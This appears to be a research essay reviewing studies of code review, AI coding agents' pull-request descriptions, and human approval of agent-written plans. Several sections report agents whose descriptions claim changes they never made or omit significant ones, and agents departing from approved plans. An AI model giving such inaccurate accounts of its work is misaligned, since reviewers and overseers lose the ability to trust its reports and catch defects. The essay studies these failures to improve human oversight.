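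A team could treat the author's notes in the same way. The reviewer would read the purpose of the change, go through the code, and only then open the notes on particular lines. Spadini and colleagues point out that scientific peer reviewers similarly have to judge a paper independently first. They also say that hiding other reviewers' comments would lead people to report the same bugs twice and learn less from each other. If the author's notes were hidden, reviewers who don't know the code would lose help when they need it most, which is one reason to delay only the detailed notes and not the description.

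In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) built and tried out tools intended to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports existing beliefs, and decision fatigue, the decline in judgement after many decisions, in reviewers. Their prototypes were mock-ups of web pages based on Gerrit.

One of them adds advice and an example to the comment box to encourage reviewers to state the problem, explain why it is a problem and suggest a solution. Another lets reviewers search for code snippets or ask an expert, although most participants in an earlier test didn't ask because they feared annoying a senior colleague. An early version also had three empty fields for alternative solutions, meant to make reviewers under time pressure think beyond the code in front of them, but participants filled in only one.

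The third prototype uses author preparation to guide the reviewer through the change. Before the review starts, the reviewer must click through the author's own comments one by one, in the order the author chose, and a red border highlights each one. The guide is meant to stop tired reviewers from skipping parts of the change. Jetzen and colleagues noted after the first test that it could bias the reviewer's comments, but they kept it.

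Reviewers also can't write comments during the tour, and every participant in the second test complained about this. The designers kept the restriction because they wanted reviewers to understand the whole change first. A reviewer who has a doubt at the second note must therefore remember it until the end. If the notes do make reviewers less critical, the tour might make the problem worse.

Three people took part in the design tests, and five experienced developers used the final prototypes. The developers rated the guide highly on a standard questionnaire about qualities such as attractiveness, efficiency and ease of learning. Jetzen and colleagues state that this evaluation was about the interface and left the psychological aspects for later, but they also write that the guide "effectively prevents" fatigue from causing skipped reviews. They observed that participants clicked through to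 the end, which doesn't show that the participants read the code carefully.

The case for such tools also relies partly on a misreading. Jetzen and colleagues cite Spadini and colleagues as showing that reviewers are subject to availability bias, the tendency to rely on whatever comes to mind most easily. About 70% of participants showed this bias in a separate test in which words flashed on a screen, but Spadini and colleagues found no significant harm from it in the code review itself. Jetzen and colleagues don't report how many defects people found with the prototypes or how many they would have found without them, so we can't tell from their evaluation whether the guide helps reviewers or misleads them.

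## Reviewing changes written and described by coding agents

A programmer who describes her own change has to reread the code and may find a mistake, as Cohen believed Cisco's authors did. A careful description is therefore some evidence that the author was careful. It is much weaker evidence when the author is a coding agent, because an agent can produce a fluent description in seconds whether or not the code works. Agents also produce changes faster than people can read them, which gives reviewers more reason to rely on the descriptions.

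The description and the code can also share a mistake. Suppose an agent fixing the clinic's reminders wrongly treats the old bookings as already stored in UTC. It will leave them unconverted and describe the fix as complete. A reviewer who checks the code against the description will find that they agree.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for descriptions that claim something the change does not do, or leave out something it does. They examined 23,247 closed PRs by five coding agents, all from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars, and flagged 406 (1.7%) as serious mismatches.

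They found these with a score from 0 to 1, since nobody could read that many PRs closely:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The scope part compares the length of the description with the amount of code changed. The file-type part checks, for example, that the PR edits test files if its description mentions tests. The task-type part checks that the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. Any PR that scored below 0.61 counted as a serious mismatch. This includes a PR that fails completely on file types but is perfect otherwise, which scores 0.6, but not one that fails completely on scope alone, which scores 0.7.

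The score does not measure whether the code behaves as the description claims. The description "Store reminder times in UTC" could score well on a code change that stores local times, if the length, the files and the wording look right. This method is therefore least likely to catch the mismatches that would matter most to a reviewer looking for bugs.

Two of the researchers labelled 600 PRs by hand to test the score. It was correct for 74% of the PRs it flagged, and it caught 55% of the clear mismatches. These rates are consistent with the score flagging 31 PRs in the sample, 23 of them correctly, and missing 19 other mismatches. If mismatches were as common among all unflagged PRs as among those in the sample, the score would have missed about 760. That number is very rough because the sample was not random, but 1.7% is probably too low.

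The researchers then labelled another 374 flagged PRs, for a total of 974, and sorted the 432 with a partial or complete mismatch by type. The most common type, at 45.4%, was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text. The mix partly reflects the search method, because a score that checks for missing test files will tend to flag descriptions that claim nonexistent tests.

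Gong and colleagues did not score descriptions by human authors in the same way, so we can't tell from their study whether agents write worse ones. In Bird and Bacchelli's study, developers at Microsoft already complained about incomplete descriptions.

### Why rejection doesn't mean detection

Projects accepted 28.3% of the flagged PRs, compared with 80.0% of the others. Gong and colleagues call this "51.7% lower", but the gap is 51.7 percentage points, or a relative drop of 65%. They suggest that unreliable descriptions undermine trust in the agents. However, the results for each agent give reason to doubt that the gap comes from reviewers spotting false descriptions and rejecting the changes.

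| Agent | Flagged PRs | Flagged PRs accepted | Other PRs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 | 50.0% | 69.3% |

Copilot wrote 234 of the flagged PRs, more than half, and projects accepted only eight of them. Excluding Copilot reduces the gap in acceptance rates from 52 points to 20. For the other four agents combined, projects accepted about 62% of the flagged PRs and 82% of the rest.

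Many of the Copilot PRs may have been unfinished, and a maintainer can close an empty PR without catching a subtle false claim. Claims about changes the agent had not made accounted for 74% of Copilot's mismatches. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

The flagged PRs received slightly less discussion, averaging 0.37 comments compared with 0.64. If reviewers had noticed mismatches and objected to them, these PRs should also have received more.

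The association with lower acceptance remained when the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. But an agent that struggles with a task may write both bad code and a bad description, and a reviewer may reject the PR because its tests fail, without reading the description. To find out whether reviewers noticed the mismatch, someone would have to study their reasons for rejecting these PRs, or run an experiment with true and false descriptions of the same code. Projects merged 115 of the flagged PRs. Some of those flags were false alarms, but in other cases somebody probably approved a change whose description was wrong.

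### Whether AI summaries follow the code

A more direct way to test an AI-written description is to change what the code does and see whether the description changes too. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to explain a program in plain English. They then made one small edit (a mutation) that changed the program's behaviour, and asked for an explanation of the new version in a fresh session. The model passed if a person could identify the edit by comparing the two explanations.

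One of the programs contains a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest number in first place. A procedure called `get_min` returns that number:

`return self.heap[0]`

The researchers changed it to return the last number in the heap instead:

`return self.heap[-1]`

GPT-4 summarised both versions as returning the smallest element. The procedure is evidently meant to do that, and its name still fits, but the edited version does something else. A reviewer who relied on the summary would see no sign of the bug.

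GPT-4 did much worse on more complex programs. The researchers wrote 12 programs with its help, three of each type, and made 81 edits per type.

| Type of program | Edits that showed in GPT-4's summaries |
|---|---|
| One function | 62 of 81 (76.5%) |
| One class | 27 of 81 (33.3%) |
| Several classes | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
| Several classes, with parts running at the same time | 14 of 81 (17.3%) |

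Size mattered in a similar way. The median program was 60 lines long when the summary reflected the edit and 116 when it did not. Because there were so few programs, and the more complex ones were probably longer, the test can't separate the effect of length from that of complexity any better than the jEdit experiment could.

Some of the failures were summaries too general to mention the edited detail, so they were accurate for both versions. Like a false summary, a general one leaves the bug hidden, but it doesn't describe the code as right.

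Newer models do better. On 150 edits to 50 short programs written by people, GPT-4 caught 49.3% and GPT-5.2 caught 85.3%. In almost half of the cases it caught, GPT-5.2 also pointed out that the code was wrong, which would help a reviewer a great deal. But most of these programs were single functions, the type on which GPT-4 had also done best. Khatib and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2 on the larger programs, and newer models have since overtaken it.

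An agent's description of its own change might be more accurate than these summaries because the agent has more information, including the instructions it received and the results of any tests it ran. But it might also be less accurate, because the agent has a record of what it set out to do and may describe that instead of what it did.

### What reviewers say about agents' changes

Reviewers say they are wary of such descriptions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten PRs written mainly by AI. Each person answered the same questions about PRs written by people and PRs written by AI.

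Of the respondents, 64.9% initially trusted the AI-written PRs less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. When part of a change was probably fine but they could not verify it in time, 19.4% would usually block the PR if a human wrote it, and 43.9% if an AI did.

The description also seemed to matter less for AI-written PRs. Respondents ranked eight review activities by the time they spent on each. For human-written PRs, understanding the author's intent from the description came first on average. For AI-written PRs it came fourth, behind reasoning about difficult logic, checking the tests and inspecting the surrounding code. Running the code rose from seventh to fifth. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

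If reviewers really work this way, a misleading description should do less harm when it comes from an agent. But the respondents were describing their own habits, and the survey put human and AI authors side by side, which may have encouraged them to report a difference. About half chose the option that they apply stricter scrutiny to AI-written code. Yet they did not report using more methods of checking: the average was 2.9 for AI-written PRs and 3.0 for human-written ones.

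### What reviewers do

Project records show less difference than the survey suggests. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 PRs by coding agents on GitHub. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, AI tools alone had reviewed another 22.7%, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

Much of this apparent neglect seems to depend on the project. Duma and colleagues also compared PRs by agents and by people in the same projects, and found that people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' PRs and 30.8% of the human ones. If reviewers were much stricter with agents, one might expect a larger difference.

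Reviewers who took part did behave differently. About a quarter of their comments on agents' PRs were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human PRs. Without those and other automated commands, the totals work out to about 43 human review comments per 100 agent PRs and 74 per 100 human PRs. These totals still include remarks such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), so fewer comments assess the code.

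The comparison did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the PRs, and a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without commenting. The records therefore can't prove that reviewers are less careful with agents' changes, but they give little support to the claim that reviewers are more careful.

*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) seems to contradict this comparison. It reports that PRs by four out of five agents received more comments on average than human PRs, and interprets this as more active engagement by reviewers. If that count includes comments by AI tools, it may be a poor measure of how much people engaged. In Duma and colleagues' data, AI tools wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' PRs in the shared projects. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* also reports that projects merged agents' PRs faster than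 human ones, which is unexpected given the survey. Easier tasks could explain some of the speed.

Experiments avoid the problem that agents and people do different work. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines each. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labeled certain passages as generated by a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

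Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for very short passages, but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for one passage of 25 lines. Their eyes jumped just as far from one point to the next. The researchers treat shorter jumps as a sign of more thorough reading, so they conclude that participants spent more time on labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly. Many participants, however, had said that they read AI-written code more thoroughly.

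That conclusion depends heavily on the measure. Participants who read the same lines for longer could also have been reading more carefully, and Khojah and colleagues cite a study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs. In their own experiment, they planted faults in the files but deliberately did not count how many of them the participants found, so the results don't show whether the extra time helped.

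Besides naming the author, the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used this prompt in their review. Some read it first to learn what the code was for. Others went back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that they agreed. Participants may therefore have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt. A prompt is a better standard for checking code than an agent's description, because it records what a person asked for before the agent wrote any code.

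Rahman, Alam and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but greater complexity made them accept more incorrect revisions. Reviewers may intend to be stricter with AI-written code and still miss more of its faults when it is complicated.

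### Knowledge from outside the change

A description can only include what its author considered. If an agent overlooks an existing procedure that it should have used, that procedure won't appear in the description or the diff. Somebody who knows the rest of the system has to point it out.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers do this. A program searched 92,042 human review comments on agents' PRs for names of existing code outside the change and found them in 6.5%. In one example, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer suggested giving more prominence to a different function, defined in a file the PR did not touch.

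Such comments were more common in larger projects. For every tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a comment named outside code rose by 35% (95% interval 15% to 59%). That would raise a probability of 6.5% to about 8.6%. Farrag accounted for accidental matches, which are more common in large projects because more names are in use. Most of the increase seems to occur between small and mid-sized projects.

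Human PRs in the same projects showed a similar pattern, with no robust difference from agent PRs. He had expected agents to need more of these pointers than people, since an agent works from whatever part of the project it receives or finds. The true share is probably higher, because the program missed many references and a reviewer may examine other files without naming them. The comments also don't show how much relevant code both the agent and the reviewer overlooked.

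### More changes for each reviewer

Someone who knows the system well can supply this knowledge only if she has time to read the change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where that time became scarce. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double the number of merged PRs per engineer within a year. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026.

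By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 PRs a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 submitted in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of PRs as AI-written by then. AI may not account for the whole increase, because when the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they attributed a 1.46-fold increase to AI.

The company's number of PRs rose 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many PRs to review. The median PR also grew, from 35 lines to 61. That is still far below Cohen's limit of 200, and limiting the size of each change would not have solved the problem.

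| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PRs reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| PRs with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| PRs that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| PRs reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting in about three reviews a month, while the number of PRs they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of those PRs carefully and still left no comments, perhaps because an AI tool had already raised the obvious problems. But Tufano and colleagues found that developers who started from an AI-written review caught no more of the planted issues than those who reviewed without one.

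An AI reviewer may not reduce the workload much either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examines projects that adopted Copilot's automated reviewer. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more PRs and about 14% more comments per PR, while bots submitted more and larger PRs.

The decline in human comments may be widespread. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged PRs per quarter, reports that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on PRs of every kind, and treats this as a sign of reduced attention. But this rate will also fall if changes get longer and reviewers write the same number of comments on each, as in the Cisco chart. People other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the PRs without detectable AI use, and the share for AI-written PRs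 was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it may be due to a few people who submit many AI-written PRs.

### What flat revert rates can show

Despite the thinner reviews at the company He and colleagues studied, the share of PRs that reverted an earlier one fell slightly. The researchers call the merge rate essentially flat, although they mention elsewhere that it drifted from 91% to 85%. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable because reverts should have risen if reviewers had begun approving many changes that immediately broke the product.

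A steady revert rate doesn't show that people were reviewing as well as before. Suppose every 100 PRs used to contain ten defects, and reviewers caught four of them. Now suppose AI tools help programmers write cleaner code, with eight defects per 100 PRs, but hurried reviewers catch only two. Six defects still get through. The revert rate would stay the same even though the detection rate had fallen from 40% to 25%. Because the company now merges about three times as many PRs, about three times as many defects would reach the product each month.

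Reverts also capture only some defects, mostly those that soon cause a visible failure. If the clinic's programmers had introduced their summer-time bug in November, nobody would have noticed it until the clocks went forward, and by then the programmers would probably have written a new fix instead of reverting a months-old change. Much of the company's AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended.

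He and colleagues estimate that, at the usage levels of April 2026, developers submitted 2.6 times as many bug-fix PRs as before, compared with 1.8 times as many PRs overall. The extra fixes may have cleared a backlog of old bugs, which would be a benefit of AI, or they may have repaired new code that reviewers should have stopped. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

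The study did check what developers submitted in the two weeks after merging an AI-written PR, and found that a bug fix in the same repository was no more likely than a new feature. This is evidence against the idea that developers often had to fix the AI-written code soon after merging it. However, the check would miss fixes made by colleagues or after the two weeks, and it doesn't show whether a fix involved the same files.

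## What the findings predict for people who approve long AI-written plans

Many coding agents can write a plan before they edit any code, and a person then approves it or sends it back. This is a form of review, and it looks easier than reading code because plans are mostly in plain English. Studies of code review suggest how a plan's length and the agent's own summary might affect the flaws people find, but plans differ from code in ways that could make those predictions wrong.

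### What plans contain

Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched 36,710 software projects on GitHub for saved plans and found 85, in ten projects (*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, 2026). The average plan had 876 words and the longest had 5,227. Someone who reads 240 words a minute without stopping to check anything would need about four minutes for the average plan and 22 for the longest.

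The most common sections covered the steps to carry out (in 54 of the 85 plans), the files and parts of the code to work on (46), and the tests that would show whether the work had succeeded (40). For example, one plan was for moving a project's automated tests from one service, Travis CI, to another, GitHub Actions. It lists the files involved and requires proof that the new setup works before the old one is removed.

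Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan is probably too vague if it lacks steps, locations or tests. Only 40 of the 85 plans had a section on testing, so more than half would fail that check. Only 21 had a section on design constraints and decisions, where a plan might say what the agent must leave alone. The researchers classified whole sections, so other plans may mention such limits elsewhere.

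These plans may not be typical. One project supplied 66 of them, and one developer contributed 67 across two projects. Only 27 had a record naming an AI tool as co-author, so the researchers could not tell who had written most of the files. They also think many more plans stay on developers' own computers.

### How developers review them

In Cursor, a widely used programming tool, the agent examines the code and writes a plan file, which the developer can read, edit or approve before the work starts. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source agent that also has a plan mode, in which it can read files but not change them. It therefore writes the plan without having tried any of the edits. Once it starts work, a separate approval system can ask the developer about individual actions or allow them automatically, depending on the settings.

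Experienced developers put a lot of effort into plans. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 of them work with agents on their own projects, then analysed 102 discussions on Reddit. Developers often revised a plan several times with the agent before letting it start. They said a good plan saved them from watching the agent and correcting it afterwards, but the study did not measure whether it did. The Reddit discussions probably overrepresent careful supervisors, because the researchers picked those with the most remarks about supervision.

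Even after this work, a plan can have gaps that its readers don't notice. One participant said that a plan can't capture everything he wants, so the agent guesses some things, and he discovers the guesses only when he reviews the finished work.

Some developers then read the plan instead of doing that review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft. Several treated the plan as a reliable record of what the agent had done. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that he didn't care what the agent did in between. But an agent can depart from its plan, just as its description of a change can fail to match the code. One of the Reddit users checked for such departures and counted any work outside the plan as a problem, even if it looked reasonable.

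The interviews took place in July and August 2025, before Cursor introduced its plan mode that October, and habits are changing. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) first studied what four prominent developers had written about their work in 2025, then surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026. The four developers had kept one planning-related task for themselves, but the agent users surveyed thought a person and an agent should share it about equally. This is weak evidence of a trend, because it compares four experts with a survey sample that was mostly German and not representative. Respondents still overwhelmingly held developers accountable for an agent's mistakes.

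### An experiment with flawed plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in an agent's plan. They recruited 347 people online to work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, and analysed the 248 who remained after exclusions for reasons such as failing an attention check. Three of the agent's initial plans were correct and three were flawed. Roughly half of the participants could edit the plans, while the others had to accept them as they were. Independently of that, about half of all participants could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan.

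All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The table shows the answers of the 127 who could not edit the plans, calculated from the study's published averages. The last column is for participants who controlled neither the plan nor the actions.

| Task | Initial plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
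| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Television repair booking | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Weekday alarm | Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Return flight | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was flawed. All the flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, where one might expect more suspicion.

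However, these averages make participants look more careless than they were, because He and colleagues counted a plan as flawed even if the agent could often succeed with it. The credit card plan led to the right result 78% of the time, so it was reasonable to trust it.

The currency plan is better evidence because it failed every time. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both in one step. This agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one exchange out. The tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan would look sensible to anyone who had forgotten it. People might be better at catching a flaw in a plan's reasoning.

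Letting people edit the plans did not improve them overall. Average quality on a five-point scale was 3.8 without editing and 3.6 to 3.7 with it. The currency plan improved slightly, from 2.0 to 2.3–2.4, but all three correct plans got worse. Editing was also more mentally demanding. One participant found planning "really challenging" and mostly kept the original plans because "they looked fine".

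The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is several generations old. Newer models write better plans, but the remaining flaws may be harder to spot, and unnecessary edits can do more damage. The participants had little at stake. They earned about £8 an hour, plus five pence for each good plan or correct result, and the accounts held no real money. The experiment did not vary plan length, so it can't show whether people would have done better with shorter plans.

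### Where plans differ from code

Suppose the clinic's programmer asks an agent to stop the late reminder texts. In this invented example, the agent states its purpose as "Store reminder times in UTC" and proposes four steps:

1. Find the code that saves reminder times.
2. Convert each time to UTC before saving it.
3. Add a test with an appointment in July.
4. Run all the tests.

Each step is correct, but none converts the bookings already in the system, so patients with those bookings will still get their texts an hour late.

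A code reviewer who doubts the author's description can compare it with the diff. The plan is the author's description of work that hasn't been done, so there is no diff yet. The programmer can compare the plan only with her own request, the existing code and what she knows about the clinic.

She can't compile or run the plan either. If she were reviewing code, she could try the change on a copy of last year's bookings and see the wrong times. The test in step 3 won't help later, because it uses a new booking and will pass. Neither a diff nor a plan marks what is missing, but a finished program gives her more ways to find it.

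On the other hand, an AI agent will answer her questions within moments, while a human author may take hours, and it will rewrite the plan at whatever length she likes. If she asks what happens to old bookings, the agent may well find its mistake, but she has to think of the question. Every rewrite also gives her another text to check. Some of the developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues complained that they had to review all of an agent's code again after each correction, because it might have made unnecessary changes elsewhere, and the same could happen with a plan.

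Mistakes are also much easier to correct in a plan. Adding a sentence would fix this one now, but after the release somebody would have to repair the bookings and apologise to patients.

### Length

If review time is fixed, people should find a smaller share of the flaws in a long plan than in a short one. In an invented example, one step in five has a flaw and the reviewer has 45 minutes. She can check a step against the existing code in two minutes, which catches 60% of flaws, or skim it in 20 seconds, which catches 10%.

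| Invented numbers | Plan of 10 steps | Plan of 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps checked | 10 | 15 |
| Steps skimmed | 0 | 45 |
| Time used | 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Flaws present | 2 | 12 |
| Flaws found, on average | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Share found | 60% | 22.5% |
| Flaws missed, on average | 0.8 | 9.3 |

She finds more than twice as many flaws in the long plan, so she might think she reviewed it better, but she also misses far more. She would need two hours to check all 60 steps as carefully as the ten.

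The example also ignores contradictions between steps. A plan with *n* steps has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of steps, so the short plan has 45 pairs and the long one has 1,770. The steps in most pairs are unrelated, but she has to work out which ones are related. The jEdit reviewers had the same trouble with delocalised defects in the large changes.

This prediction has the best support of the four, although none of the evidence comes from plans. Reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in the large jEdit changes, though these were also more complex. The programmers Kemerer and Paulk studied removed a larger share of defects when they read slowly. The claim that reviewers at Cisco found defects at a constant hourly rate would imply the same decline, but it is too uncertain to add much support.

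The prediction could fail because a longer plan may describe the same work in more detail, and the detail can expose a flaw. If the clinic's agent had written 12 steps instead of four, it might have stated that old bookings need no conversion, and the programmer could have objected. "If you provide a high level plan, you get high level code," one of the developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues.

To test the effect of length alone, experimenters could show the same ten steps, with the same flaws, to two groups of reviewers. One group would see them as a complete plan, the other would see them as part of a 60-step plan, and both would have the same amount of time to review. If both groups found those flaws equally often, and the experiment was large enough to detect a meaningful drop, the prediction would be wrong.

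### Later steps

Reviewers will probably also find fewer flaws in the later steps of a plan, because they get tired or run out of time. The main evidence is the experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which position clearly mattered for only one of the two defects.

Files in a pull request usually appear in alphabetical order, which is arbitrary, but the steps of a plan appear in the order the agent will carry them out. Someone who has followed the plan from the beginning may therefore understand the last steps best. The riskiest action may also come late, as in the plan that removes the old test service at the end, and a sensible reviewer might turn to it first. But many plans end with routine-looking tests, which are easy to skim.

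To test the prediction, researchers could take steps that make sense in either order, plant a flaw in one, and swap their positions for half of the reviewers. They would need several different flaws, since the two in the earlier experiment gave such different results. The prediction would fail if reviewers found the flaws as often in the last steps as in the first. Time spent on each step would be a poorer measure, because people may spend longer on the first steps to work out what the plan is about.

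### Missing steps

The third prediction is that reviewers will check the steps against the agent's stated purpose and miss what the plan leaves out. The clinic's plan does everything needed to "store reminder times in UTC", but it falls short of what the programmer asked for, which was to stop the late texts. If she accepts the agent's narrower wording as the goal, she has no reason to think of the old bookings.

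The evidence for this is thin. Cohen did not base his fear of a "matching game" on an experiment, and Spadini and colleagues' only evidence that participants relied on the author's tests is that some said they did. The participant who discovered an agent's guesses only in the finished work had presumably read the plan without noticing them, but that is one person's account.

There is also good reason to expect the opposite, since knowing the purpose can help a reviewer notice what is missing. Unlike a code reviewer, a person who approves a plan often asked for the work herself, so she already has an idea of what the result should be. The prediction is more plausible when somebody else requested the work, or when she doesn't know the code.

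Experimenters could write the same mistake into a plan in two ways. One version would include a false step, such as "Leave the old bookings as they are, because they are already in UTC." The other would not mention the old bookings. Half of the people reading each version would see the agent's statement of purpose, and the other half would see only the original request. If people found the missing step as often as the false one, and the agent's statement did not make them overlook the missing step more often, the prediction would be wrong.

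### Doing without the summary

Summaries can mislead, but the studies of code review suggest that people would understand less without them, especially if they are new to the code. None of the experiments in the earlier sections gave some reviewers a description and withheld it from others, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

A description may help less with plans than with code. A plan is already in prose, and the 85 plans from GitHub averaged 13.5 headings. The person who requested the work already knows why she wanted it, and if she gets stuck, she can ask the agent about a single step. By contrast, a reviewer who receives 400 lines of unfamiliar code with no description has to work out its purpose from the code.

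A randomised comparison would be easy to run. Some people would get the plan with the agent's summary and others without it, and everyone would have the same amount of time. They would then answer questions such as which files the agent will edit, what will happen to existing data, and which step they could not undo. If the group without the summary answered just as well, removing it would not reduce understanding. The experimenters should also count the flaws each group finds, because a summary could improve people's answers and still distract them from a missing step.

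The summary in that comparison has to be accurate, because people given an inaccurate one might do worse simply because they believed something false. A separate group could receive a summary that leaves out one of the plan's riskier steps, to measure how many people notice the omission.

### When a model writes the explanation

Cohen believed that author preparation works because authors find their own mistakes while explaining. When an agent writes both the plan and its explanation, no person goes through that process.

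Models might get some of the same benefit. GPT-5.2 often pointed out errors in the programs Khatib and colleagues had it summarise, but it was reading them in a fresh session. An agent that has just decided that old bookings are already in UTC is likely to repeat the claim in its explanation. OpenDev has an optional phase in which the agent criticises its own reasoning before it acts. This may catch slips, but it may not catch a false assumption that the agent brings to both the reasoning and the criticism.

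Some developers therefore give the plan to a different model. On Reddit, one described having Claude write the plan and Codex criticise it until the two agree. This takes little time and may well catch some flaws. But agreement between the models does not prove that the plan is right, since both may lack the information that the clinic has old bookings to convert. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who said he trusted a result more when two agents agreed, and they compared this to relying on social proof.

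People also learn from planning. Another Reddit user said that writing a detailed plan gave them a very clear understanding of how the features should work. If the agent does all the writing, the developer may not gain that understanding, even if the plan is just as good. Some developers gain some of it by having the agent question them about a task until it finds no more gaps. They then have to make the decisions themselves, although the agent still chooses the questions.

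Experimenters could easily measure whether a model corrects its own plan while explaining it. They could give a model plans with known flaws, ask it to explain each plan for a reviewer and revise it where necessary, and count the flaws that remain. They should compare this with simply asking the model to reread each plan, and repeat the test with plans the model wrote earlier in the same session. If explaining helps only in fresh sessions, that would suggest using a separate model for the explanation.

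### Shorter plans

Asking the agent for a shorter plan is the simplest response to the length problem, but it can make the plan worse. The agent may leave things out or combine steps. The currency plan in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment failed because one step contained two exchanges, and a limit on words or steps would encourage more steps like that.

It is safer to limit the amount of work in each plan. Several developers in the studies by Dhanorkar and colleagues and Park and colleagues already divide a task into small pieces before handing it to an agent, and one said this produced better work. But reviewing the smaller plans takes longer. In the invented example, the reviewer would need two hours to check six plans of ten steps, compared with the 45 minutes she spent on the plan of 60. If she spent only 45 minutes on all six, she would have to skim most of the steps again. She could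 also miss a contradiction between two plans, just as reviewers can miss a defect that spans two pull requests.

Some developers tell the agent what it must not do or which files it may edit. Repeating these limits in the plan can be worth the extra lines, because the reviewer can check them quickly and later compare the finished work with them. But these limits will not cover a danger that neither the developer nor the agent thought of.

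### Approval in stages

A person can approve a long plan in stages, letting the agent carry out each stage and checking the result before approving the next. After each stage she has a diff to read and a program to run, which the plan alone doesn't give her. The plan to move a project's tests to GitHub Actions has a natural stopping point after the new system works and before the agent removes the old one.

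Some evidence suggests that checking during the work catches errors that nobody could find in the plan. For the trip to Japan in *Plan-Then-Execute*, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. It got the right result in 3% to 6% of cases when it worked alone, and in 22% or 23% when participants could correct each action. More than three-quarters of attempts still failed with those corrections allowed.

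Approving a plan in stages is slower, because the agent has to wait and the reviewer has to return to the task several times. She may also approve a first stage that makes sense on its own but commits her to a bad approach. A short outline of the later stages would reduce that risk, though it can't show details the agent hasn't worked out yet. *Plan-Then-Execute* recommends letting users change the plan after the agent has started, which its participants could not do. Stages offer little protection if the first one includes an irreversible action, such as a payment.

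### Reading the steps before the summary

The reviewer could reread her original request, go through the plan's steps, note anything missing, and only then open the agent's summary. She would judge the steps by her own goal, and any conflict between her notes and the summary would alert her to a misunderstanding. Tufano and colleagues suggested a similar delay for AI-written code reviews.

This order is hardest on people who don't know the code, because they most need an introduction. They may give up on a long plan or misread its first steps. Reviewing in this order also takes longer, and a busy reviewer may open the summary straight away. One compromise is to show the request and a one-sentence purpose in the requester's own words first, and delay only the agent's account of how it will do the work.

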